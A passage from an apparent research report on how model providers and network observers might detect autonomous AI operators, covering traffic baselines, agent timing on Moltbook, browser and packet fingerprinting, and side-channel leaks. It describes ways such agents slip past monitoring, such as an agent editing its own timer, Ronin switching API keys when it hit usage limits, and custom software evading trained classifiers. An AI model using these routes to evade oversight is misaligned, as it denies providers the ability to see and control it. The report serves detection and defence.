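At 100 requests per second, the second formula gives 0.1. At one request every four seconds it gives 2, although the arrivals are just as random. A quiet group can therefore look bursty because it receives no requests in most seconds. The small dense models seem to have been the busiest group, so the stable order may partly reflect that some classes of model are always busier than others.

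The statistical model in *FineServe* supports this interpretation. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the intervals between requests in each five-minute window. The distribution's shape parameter, α, determines how regular the intervals are. Their coefficient of variation is 1/√α, so an α of 4 gives 0.5, which is fairly regular, and an α of 0.25 gives 2, which is bursty. Small dense models had a lower α than larger dense models, so their intervals were burstier, even though their request counts were the least bursty of all. A provider that took its normal range from one study and its burstiness formula from the other would flag the wrong customers.

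The gamma distribution alone didn't account for how often several requests to the small dense models arrived in the same millisecond. For that group, Zhang and colleagues added a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts that vary more than they would if requests arrived at random. The other groups had too little traffic to need it.

*FineServe* has no customer identifiers, so it cannot show whether any individual customer was stable. Its measure of "long-term" change compares each five-minute window with the next, which is little help in deciding whether a baseline from March still works in May. Class averages are most useful for judging new customers with no history, because a provider could expect different behaviour from someone using a small, cheap model than from someone using a very large one.

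### A year of drift

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, with 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic followed a daily and weekly rhythm all year, but most other things changed. DeepSeek's models dominated at first and then lost share to newer ones. The median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median input stayed in the thousands. By early 2026, users were also sending their next request sooner, which Nixon and colleagues suggest may be partly due to agents.

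Some of this drift came from newer customers, who tended to send longer prompts than those who joined earlier. A provider's overall baseline could therefore become outdated even if no existing customer changed their habits.

Many ordinary customers would look suspicious to a simple detector. One heavy user spent most of a month on a few models, then briefly tried many others. One model was nearly idle until dozens of accounts started using it at about the same time, possibly because related accounts were sharing the work to stay within the platform's limits. Coordinated fraudulent accounts can look similar. Most models had bursty traffic, and busy periods tended to follow other busy periods, so a sudden rise that lasts for hours is not unusual in itself.

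Nixon and colleagues show individual users' activity only over 30-day periods. Researchers have measured how quickly people's location profiles go out of date, but none of these studies does the same for an individual customer's baseline. The year of data could be used to measure this, since it is public and includes anonymous user identifiers.

### Ordinary agents have caught up

The biggest change since *ServeGen* is the growth of legitimate agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens. The paper counts tokens as "agentic" if the model's response ended by calling a tool, for example to run code or read a file.

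| Month | Share that was agentic | Trillions of agentic tokens | Trillions of tokens overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 2.23 |
| September 2025 | 8.5% | 1.82 | 21.42 |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 5.60 | 26.01 |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 38.90 | 76.89 |
| June 2026 | 63.8% | 120.16 | 188.34 |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 76.8% | 371.10 | 483.26 |

Agentic traffic grew about 200-fold in the year to September 2026. Its share had stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 percent for four months before Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 29 September 2025. It then rose every month. The timing doesn't prove that one product caused the rise, and these figures include programmers who approve every step as well as agents working alone. But a provider's baseline for normal use from the summer of 2025 would have been a poor guide to traffic the following spring.

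*FineServe* appeared in July 2026, but it lists no models from 2026, so its data probably predate most of this growth. More recent studies describe traffic quite unlike a conversation. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, examined a sample of 761 million model calls from 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in June 2026. The sample averaged more than 50 calls per session and about 125,000 tokens per call. Liu and colleagues report that people give instructions only occasionally, and each instruction sets off a long series of calls that the agent makes by itself. Another study of coding agents, *TraceLab* (2026), found an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool uses per task.

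Agents that do other kinds of work also send long inputs and get short replies. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.7 million requests over two weeks on a large platform for general-purpose agents. The median request had 70,026 tokens of input and only 188 of output, because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model to get one short command. When an agent was making a series of tool calls, its requests started about 8 seconds apart. In the conversations Xiang and colleagues studied a year earlier, successive messages were typically around 100 seconds apart.

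Ordinary customers who use coding agents now produce high volume, long inputs and rapid repeated calls, which would once have made an account stand out.

### Work at all hours

Round-the-clock activity has become ordinary for some customers too. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude Code because some customers were running it "continuously in the background, 24/7", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The company expected the limits to affect less than 5 percent of subscribers. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

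VentureBeat reported that under the new limits, most customers on the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of use per week with the model Sonnet 4. A week has 168 hours, so these customers could run at least one copy continuously without exceeding the limit.

Total traffic still falls at night. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6 percent of the daytime level. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found the fewest requests between 6 and 8 a.m. and the most between 3 and 4 p.m., and attributed much of the weekday peak to automated calls, which would make sense if people start their agents when they get to work. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that the personal share of Claude conversations rises from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, with a similar pattern in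 Claude Code and API traffic.

These are totals, and a total can fall sharply at night even if thousands of accounts send requests around the clock. Zheng and colleagues separated tasks that people started from tasks that started automatically. The automatic ones made up 35.8 percent of tasks and were spread much more evenly over the day. Many belonged to jobs that repeated at least every half hour. An account that sends requests at 3 a.m. every night may just be running an automatic inbox check.

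The automatic tasks were also small, and half lasted less than 8 seconds. The heaviest 5 percent of sessions produced 56.1 percent of all requests, and most of those requests came from sessions in which people had started every task. So on this platform, a very large session was more likely to have begun with a person than with a timer. An AI operator could still have run such a session, since a person may have set its goal.

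Pauses are also hard to interpret. An account that goes quiet at midday might belong to a programmer at lunch or to an agent waiting for a program to finish. In *TraceLab*, the 4 percent of tool calls that took longer than a minute accounted for 85 percent of the total time spent on tools, and some took hours. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of traffic from three agent services and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working.

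Long stretches of work without human input may be a better sign. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, 99 percent of the tasks that people started were over within 24.5 minutes, so an operator that worked on one task for three days would be very unusual. But the remaining 1 percent comes to about 9,000 tasks in two weeks on a single platform, and an operator could work through a series of short tasks instead. The provider also has to know when a person last intervened. The logs behind *SMetric* (2026), a study of a commercial coding agent, record whether a person or the agent triggered each request. A company that sells only API access may not get that information, because the customer's software decides when to send a request.

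### When a customer changes model

The staff of a small law firm might send 400 questions a day to a reasoning model between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. and get answers that are usually about 900 tokens long. After three months, the provider would have a good baseline for the account.

The firm then switches to an agent built on a newer model. The staff ask the same 400 questions, but the agent makes 8.8 calls for each one, so the account now sends about 3,500 requests a day. The inputs are many times longer because the agent keeps resending the documents it has read, and the typical output falls to about 190 tokens. The firm also sets the agent to check its inbox every 30 minutes, including at night. Normal use has changed the account's volume, length, timing and hours all at once. The firm is invented, but the number of calls per question is the average from *TraceLab*, and the new output length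 is close to the median from Zheng and colleagues.

If the provider keeps the old baseline, the account will set off alarms every day until somebody turns them off. If the provider learns a new one, it has to decide how much of the recent activity to accept as normal. If someone stole the firm's API key in the same week as the switch, the thief's requests would become part of the new baseline, as the hidden training did in Kimpson's test on a GPU.

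A baseline built over 90 days, MITRE's example period, is slow to absorb changes. On OpenRouter, the agentic share more than doubled between December 2025 and March 2026, so a 90-day baseline would have been out of date almost as soon as it was finished. A seven-day baseline would keep up better, but an intruder who went unnoticed for a week would become part of it. Total traffic on OpenRouter also grew by an average of about 30 percent a month in the year to September 2026. Some of that growth came from new customers, but a provider that re-learns its baseline every month probably still has to tolerate a good deal of growth from existing ones.

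A popular release makes matters worse because many customers change their usage at the same time. The provider then gets the most false alarms when it knows least about what normal use looks like, and it will be tempted to reset every customer's baseline.

Each request specifies a model, so the provider knows exactly when a firm switched models and can compare it with other customers who made the same change. A ninefold rise in the firm's requests is unremarkable if theirs rose about as much, but a 200-fold rise would probably justify contacting the firm. The provider can also keep the parts of the firm's old baseline that a new model shouldn't affect, such as the payment card, the countries the requests come from and the hours when staff start their tasks.

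Comparison with other customers is less helpful when the account has always belonged to an AI operator. If the operator switches models in the same week as thousands of ordinary customers, its request lengths and timing may change much as theirs do, and the provider will have to relearn its habits.

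## Timing of AI agents on Moltbook

When an operator changes its model, a timer in the surrounding software may keep running unchanged. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that officially admits only AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and gave researchers their first chance to look for the regular activity such timers produce in thousands of agents at once. The forum published the time of every post, so anyone could study it without a company's private logs.

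Moltbook became famous within days because its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. It was unclear how much of this people had told them to write. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that a flaw let people post directly as any agent. Li tried to distinguish the agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting, mainly from the times of their posts.

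### How an OpenClaw agent wakes up

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, free software that works with any language model and stays active in the background on a user's machine. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe its scheduler, known as the heartbeat:

1. At a set interval, OpenClaw sends the model a short prompt to wake it.
2. The agent reads a checklist in a text file called HEARTBEAT.md. If its owner has connected it to Moltbook, one item on the list is to fetch the latest instructions from Moltbook's server.
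3. The agent follows those instructions. It looks at the newest posts and may comment on one or write its own.
4. It does nothing more until the next wake-up.

An agent can also act between wake-ups, for example when its owner gives it a task or another account mentions it.

Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while an agent that a person kept prompting would post whenever the person felt like it. The measure was the coefficient of variation of those intervals. Suppose two agents each make five posts, with these intervals between them in minutes:

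Agent A: 240, 245, 235, 240

Agent B: 5, 600, 20, 335

Agents A and B both have a mean interval of 240 minutes. The standard deviation is about 3.5 minutes for agent A and 246 minutes for agent B, so their coefficients of variation are about 0.01 and 1.03. Li would class agent A as autonomous and agent B as human-influenced.

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 authors from the forum's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of them had posted at least five times, the minimum for classifying an author.

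| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classed 15.3 percent of these authors as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced. Li also traced six of the themes that made the forum famous to the first account to post about each. Three of those accounts posted irregularly, one was ambiguous and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous, and Li concluded that people were behind most of the dramatic content.

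Five posts give only four intervals, too few to measure spread reliably. Random posting times would give a coefficient of variation of 1 over a long period, but typically about 0.75 over four intervals, so some accounts look more regular than they are. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, some accounts that had seemed regular turned out not to be, which lowered the share of autonomous accounts by 4.7 percentage points. An influx of new accounts, many of them apparently regular, almost offset this fall.

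### The shutdown as a test

Li did not know the true status of any account and so had to check the method another way. In a first, smaller analysis, irregular authors were somewhat more likely to be owned by a throwaway account and to post promotional material. In the full dataset, Li found almost no relationship between timing and either sign, which left a security breach as the main evidence for the method.

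The breach forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li. When the forum returned on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login token, so a person had to log each agent in again. Li expected the first agents back to be those whose operators were actively prompting them. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

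The 36.9 percent is probably left over from Li's first analysis, which covered 7,807 authors, required only three posts, and found almost exactly the same share. The share in Li's main results is 54.8 percent. If the 87.7 percent also comes from the first analysis, the comparison is fair but uses a classification that Li has since replaced. Otherwise, the 87.7 percent should be compared with the 54.8 percent, which reduces the gap from 51 percentage points to 33.

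A more serious problem is that every agent needed a person to log it in. The order in which agents returned therefore shows how soon their owners noticed that the forum was back. Someone who had spent the weekend reading Moltbook would notice quickly, even if their agent had written every post by itself.

Li also gives two contradictory explanations. The first is that regular agents came back later because their owners had to notice the outage. The second is that regular agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did, which Li uses to explain why 47.9 percent of authors active between 3 and 6 February were autonomous. Both figures could be right, since one covers six hours and the other three days, but the second explanation conflicts with the cancelled logins.

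The outage may also have made agents look irregular. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten such intervals, has a coefficient of 0. Adding one 44-hour interval raises it to about 1.5, so Li's method would class an agent on a perfect timer as human-influenced. All agents that posted before the breach and soon after the restart would have such a gap, but agents that joined later would not. This could account for some of the 87.7 percent.

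The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, but elsewhere gives a start date of 1 February, which would make it about 44. Li also counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the forum should have been offline whichever start date is correct. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that it may contain errors. The shutdown is weak support for the method, and the true share of autonomous agents could be far from 15.3 percent.

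### Irregular but too fast to be human

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied Moltbook for longer, from 27 January to 9 March, and looked at the 100 most active agents still running at the end. They classed 99 of them as irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. Most of these would probably count as human-influenced under Li's method. But their median interval between actions was under four minutes, and for many it was under one. The busiest agent made 58,995 posts and comments with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person to have written them.

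These agents worked in bursts with idle periods between them. About 26 percent of the intervals between actions were shorter than a second. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the agents were sending their actions in batches. They tested and firmly rejected the hypothesis that the agents were responding independently to one post after another, which would have made the intervals look random.

A regular timer can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes, makes ten comments one second apart and goes idle. Nine intervals last one second and the tenth lasts 1,791. The mean is 180 seconds and the standard deviation is 537, so the coefficient of variation is about 3, and the agent rates as more irregular than the person-like agent B.

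Li avoided much of this problem by counting posts and ignoring comments, so the two studies don't contradict each other directly. The 100 busiest agents are also unlikely to be typical. But leaving out comments doesn't help if an agent wakes on time and then decides not to post, which OpenClaw agents often can. If an agent wakes at regular intervals and has the same chance p of posting each time, the coefficient of the intervals between its posts is

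CV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at every wake-up scores 0, one that posts at half of them scores 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them scores 0.95. An agent would have to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5 and count as autonomous. The accounts Li classed as human-influenced typically posted five times a day. An agent that woke every 30 minutes and posted that often would score about 0.95 with no human involvement, and one missed night could raise its score above 1.

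Lewis (2026) argues in *Autoreflection* that regular timing can be enough to establish that an account is automated, since hardly anyone would post exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. Irregular timing is evidence of a human poster but doesn't settle the question, because an autonomous agent may also post irregularly: another account may mention it, it may reach a limit on its use of a model and try again later, or its owner may close the laptop or run out of money for tokens.

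Lewis illustrates this with three irregular agents whose speed showed they were machines. One of them, eudaemon_0, made 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the one before. Two of its comments, each more than 700 characters long, appeared less than a millisecond apart. Another, void_watcher, was active for barely two days and published nearly everything in a single session of about eight hours. During that session it published three different replies within 1.1 seconds, each to a comment only about three minutes old. A person could not have written those replies in advance or typed them that quickly.

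Speed of this kind proves that a program wrote and sent the text, but a person could still have told void_watcher to answer its comments. Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. Li argues that it would take people too much effort to imitate a four-hour rhythm over dozens of posts, but any scheduling program can do it, and Li concedes that a determined owner could set up prompts in advance.

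### Night work and rest

Because people have to sleep, long breaks and quiet nights might be better signs of human control than irregular intervals. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that the agents resembled their owners in topics, values and style. The resemblance could be explained by owners secretly writing the posts, so the paper used long breaks and quiet nights to check for this.

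Luo and colleagues looked for four signs of a human author in agents with at least three posts:

- less than 10 percent of posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time, when an agent that posts evenly would make about a third of them
- a break of more than 12 hours
- unusually uneven numbers of posts from hour to hour
- more than 90 percent of posts at the weekend

They flagged an agent if it showed at least three of the four. This flagged 942 agents, or 8.8 percent of the sample, while Li's coefficient flagged 2,142, or 20.1 percent. Both percentages are low because most agents had too few posts to test. Among the 4,197 that had enough, the new method flagged about 22 percent and Li's about 51 percent, so the apparent number of people behind the agents more than doubles with Li's method. Luo and colleagues still found the similarity between agents and owners after removing either group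 of flagged agents, which supports their finding but doesn't show which method is more accurate.

Night activity is also an imperfect sign of automation. Luo and colleagues used US Eastern Time for everyone, but midnight to 8 a.m. in New York is 1 p.m. to 9 p.m. in Singapore, where at least one agent in Lewis's study had its owners. A person there who posted every afternoon would look like an automated agent active overnight. Posts across the whole forum were spread almost evenly over the 24 hours. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence of automation, but owners in many time zones would also even out the total.

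The data covered only the forum's first week, and many agents had made just three or four posts. An agent that posts three times in five days must have a break of more than 12 hours, whether or not a human controls it. The only weekend in the data came just as Moltbook was becoming popular, so many agents would have done most of their posting then. The agent void_watcher, whose replies were too quick for a human, was silent for much longer than 12 hours, so it would have shown at least one of the four signs.

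A longer study that used each owner's real time zone could solve some of these problems, though many ordinary accounts are active all night too.

### Whose rhythm is it?

The studies don't agree on how often the agents wake. Li gives a minimum of four hours between visits to Moltbook. Luo and colleagues give OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same interval in Moltbook's instructions. All three may be right, since Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to those instructions in 40 days. Li's results suggest that four hours was not the usual interval. Agents classed as autonomous typically made 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that woke every four hours and posted once each time would make only six.

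Somebody set each of these intervals. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and woke them every 20 minutes for a week. Each agent should have had 504 sessions but had only about 400. Some sessions ran into server or model limits, and the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, so some of the departures from the 20-minute interval were also their choice.

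Moltbook could change its agents' behaviour too, because they kept fetching new instructions from its server. After it redesigned the heartbeat instructions at the start of March, daily posts fell by half. Zerhoudi and colleagues also traced two big swings in February, one towards comments and one towards posts, to changes in the instructions. Agents tended to ignore general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A baseline from February would have been wrong in March for thousands of agents at once, even if none had changed its model or owner.

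The software and whoever configures it therefore set the rhythm, which should stay the same when the model changes, much as an army's timetable could stay the same when its callsigns changed. But each army had its own timetable, while thousands of OpenClaw users have left theirs on the default. A 30-minute rhythm may identify the software, just as differences in timing can help to tell commercial web agents apart, but it is very weak evidence of who is using it.

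Agents may also stop too soon for an observer to learn their habits. In a 40-day study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 92.7 percent of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped before the study ended, so a 90-day baseline would have been impossible for nearly all of them.

Timing was more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found that four accounts made 32 percent of the comments collected in the first stage of the study, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script was working through a list. The 12-second gap soon disappeared as the accounts switched to sending comments in batches and then stopped commenting. Their comments were also more varied than usual, which Li accepts as evidence against a single operator. The timing probably identifies a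 shared program or plan, but not the person or AI system behind it.

A model provider would see an agent's schedule more clearly than Moltbook's readers could, because the agent has to call the model at every wake-up to read its checklist, even when it doesn't post. If an agent posts at a tenth of its wake-ups, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of about 0.95, while the gaps between its wake-up calls to the model would have one close to 0. The provider would have to separate these calls from the owner's other uses of the account. Many other accounts would also look similar, since Zheng and colleagues found that many ordinary automatic jobs repeat at least every half hour.

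None of this helps much with an AI operator that sets its own schedule. Lewis notes that OpenClaw agents can edit files on the machine they run on, unless their owner has restricted them, so an agent with enough access could change its own timer. Even without trying to hide, an operator might sensibly check a running program every minute, then wait six hours for someone to answer an email. Its activity would come in bursts separated by long silences, depending on the work. Li's method, which most easily recognises agents that post on a timer, would class it as human-influenced.

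A gap in one account's activity may not mean that the operator has stopped. Ronin, another of the agents Lewis studied, complained on Moltbook about limits on its use of a model and reported building a system that switched to a different API key when it reached a limit. The switch would look like a pause in the first key's log.

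## Recognising an agent from its network traffic

When an agent like Ronin switches to a second API key, someone watching its internet connection can still see it sending requests. That observer might be an internet provider, an office network administrator, or a cloud company whose machine the agent runs on. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides what the requests contain but not the timing, direction, or size of each packet.

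Researchers call a recognisable set of such traits a fingerprint, and they use the word for answers to three different questions:

1. Is this an agent or a person?
2. Which product is it, such as ChatGPT's agent or Claude's?
3. Which actor is running it?

A human fingerprint identifies one person, so the word suggests an answer to the last question. Nearly all the experiments concern the other two.

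### Six agents on a test website

In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues studied web agents, which operate a browser to carry out tasks. They built a seven-page website and sent six agents through it 30 times each, with the same instructions every time. Three were open-source (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), and the others were the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. Some pages contained small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the mouse was over a panel. Thirty people and three conventional web crawlers visited the site for comparison.

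For each visit, they recorded the timing of requests, the settings the browser used to open its connection, the headers (labels that a browser attaches to each request), and the visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movements. They trained a classifier on 29 runs of each visitor and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every run had been used for testing.

| Measurement | Accuracy | Who can take it |
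|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 85.7% | The website; approximately, anyone on the connection |
| Connection settings | 76.7% | The website; in part, anyone on the connection |
| Headers | 82.0% | The website |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | The website |
| All four | 100% | The website |

(The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which run no scripts and so leave no record of behaviour.)

Only the website's owner can therefore achieve the perfect scores. An outside observer must rely on timing and the opening message of each connection, which a browser sends before encryption starts.

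The connection settings mostly divided the agents into two groups. Browser Use and Skyvern listed their preferred encryption methods in one order, and the other four agents listed them in another. Kang and colleagues think the host machine probably explains this, because Chrome changes the order depending on whether the processor has special hardware for one of the methods. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical settings and headers, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from either. Timing separated these three much better.

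Headers were more useful for spotting automation. In 89 percent of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no ordinary browser produces. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) recommends looking for requests that don't specify a preferred language, since people's browsers normally specify one. That test would have caught four of the six agents, but not Browser Use or Skyvern, which always specified a language.

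Behavioural data gave the best results partly because of the puzzles. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button, and the other four agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The classifier's data included which pages each agent visited, so some of its perfect score probably comes from the design of this website and would not carry over to a shop or a news site.

The agents also differed in speed and consistency. Claude's was fast and the most consistent, while Gemini's was slow but evenly paced. ChatGPT's worked in short bursts with long pauses, and 7 of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. Browser Use changed speed from run to run, and its typing varied the most.

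AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier was distinguishing the software around the model. Such a fingerprint might survive a change of model, as with the timers on Moltbook.

Two other teams got similar results. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) distinguished six web agents from people and from each other using single requests. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and compared them with 56 students. Their classifier made almost no mistakes when it used typing, scrolling and mouse movements. For example, people moved the mouse in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target.

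These results answer the first two questions well under test conditions, though the human comparison in *Whose Agent Are You?* has a flaw. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use a researcher's laptop, so when the classifier recognised "humans" from connection settings and headers, it may have been recognising the laptop.

### What packet sizes give away

An observer can also watch the traffic between a user and a language model. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption adds a constant amount, C, to the size of each message:

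encrypted size = original size + C

Packet sizes therefore reveal token lengths, and the gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced the tokens. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether this information was enough to identify a conversation's topic. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions they had held back. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate.

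McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,001 were about money laundering. For the same 17 models, they projected that a classifier could find 20 percent of those conversations without a single false alarm. This seems to overcome the base-rate problem, but the evidence for it is thin. The published figures imply that each test contained only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among 2,300 is equivalent to about 4.3 among 10,000, so a classifier that found half of the target conversations would have a precision of

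0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 0.10

The projections for four of the models fall from 100 percent to 10.5 percent at that detection rate, apparently because of one mistake. A test with no false alarms in 2,300 conversations also can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 800. At that rate, precision would be under 2 percent even with the classifier set to detect only a fifth of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

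McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add filler of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. On one Microsoft-hosted model, filler reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9, though McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably not a practical risk with current methods. The scores for all 28 models predate the fixes, so they don't show how much the repaired services leak today.

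Providers could send several tokens at once or mix in fake packets, but neither fully removed the leak, and fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) explains that a defence that hides packet sizes can leave the timing exposed, and vice versa. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), sending data at a constant rate makes identification less accurate but requires more than twice the bandwidth.

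Filler also does little to hide the order in which an agent works. An agent that creates an image, for example, sends some text, goes quiet while it waits, and then transfers a large file. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to recognise 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have customised for particular tasks. They divided each recording into 1,800 slices of time and counted the packets and bytes travelling in each direction. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect.)

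Traffic may also show what kind of work a group of agents is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, bargaining and contract analysis, and identified the kind of task correctly up to 90.7 percent of the time. All the agents used the same model, so the differences in traffic came from the work. In a separate test, the researchers identified with 97.7 percent accuracy which of ten models was answering, which suggests that an observer might notice when an operator switches models. But they ran everything on their own server, without a commercial provider's defences or the delays of a busy network.

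### An agent that is not on the list

Most of these experiments use closed-set evaluation, in which the true answer is always one of the candidates. A classifier trained on only six agents will label a seventh as whichever of the six it most resembles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't identify an agent it wasn't trained on. This is a serious limitation for finding AI operators, which may well run on software written or modified for the purpose.

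Zhang and colleagues included unfamiliar agents in one test, and their F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848. But only 428 of the recordings, less than 6 percent, were of unfamiliar GPTs. The other 7,311 were of the 50 familiar ones. Users had created 755,297 GPTs by October 2024. Even among the 500 most popular, a third of visits went to GPTs outside the top 50, so an observer would see a much larger share of unfamiliar GPTs than the test included.

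The traits that identify an agent can change. During the study by Wang and colleagues, the browser traits of ChatGPT's agent changed, probably because OpenAI had updated it. Behaviour may also change. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agent pasted its text, while Skyvern typed up to 20 characters of each entry key by key and filled in any remainder directly. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports almost the opposite, with ChatGPT's agent typing each character and Skyvern hardly using the keyboard. The two teams may have tested different versions or settings, but a classifier trained on the typing one team observed could easily have misidentified the other team's agents. Neither team tested its classifier on later versions of the agents.

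A new task can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on a third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits, which don't depend on the task, raised it to at least 0.93. Instructions can also change an agent's behaviour. Claude's agent normally filled in text fields directly but switched to typing when the researchers told it not to paste.

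An observer would therefore have to keep collecting new examples of every agent, just as a model provider has to keep updating its picture of normal customer traffic.

### One product, many customers

None of the experiments tried to distinguish two customers using the same product. ChatGPT has around 50 million paying users, according to figures Wang and colleagues cite, so even identifying its agent perfectly leaves a great many possible actors.

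A machine's traits could link an AI operator's accounts to each other, though not to a name. The 56 students in *FP-Agent* used their own computers, which produced 57 different browser fingerprints. If an operator runs its agents on one unusual computer, the same rare combination of traits might appear in several supposedly unrelated accounts. This method works badly for agents that run on their maker's servers, because all the customers share the same kind of machine. Manus, one such agent, had the same browser fingerprint in 96.6 percent of its runs.

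Some agents identify themselves. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a website can check which service sent them. Participation is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as examples of those that don't take part. A signature identifies only the product that sent the request, so an investigator would need the account records of the company that runs the agent to find the customer behind it.

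### The cost to ordinary users

Several of these studies were meant to warn people about surveillance. McDonald and Bar Or chose money laundering as their example, but a government could use the same method to find people who ask about political dissent or an illness.

Knowing which agent someone uses can reveal personal information even when the topic of the conversation is unknown. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to assess what opening each of 12,432 widely used GPTs would directly reveal about the user. It flagged occupation for 3,184 of them, religious belief for 159 and health for 110.

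They also tried to infer the occupations of 49 real people from the agents they used. The right occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 67 percent achieved by always guessing the three most common groups among those people. The top guess alone was right 46 percent of the time, a larger improvement over the 27 percent achieved by always naming the most common group. The study relied on participants' own accounts of which agents they would use, and it simulated the errors that an observer of their traffic would make.

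The privacy objection doesn't depend on that result. To find a few AI operators by watching connections, an observer has to record and classify everyone's traffic. Nearly all of that traffic belongs to ordinary users, so most of the people the observer misclassified would be ordinary users too. The fixes a provider can make to protect them also make an AI operator's conversations harder to classify.

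The companies best placed to investigate need traffic analysis least. A model provider already has its customers' request logs and account details, and a website can measure its visitors' behaviour directly. Internet providers and governments would gain the most from watching encrypted connections, but they would be watching people who never agreed to it. Traffic analysis is easier to justify when a cloud company already has a reason to suspect one rented machine and examines only that machine's traffic.

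## The distillation campaigns against Claude

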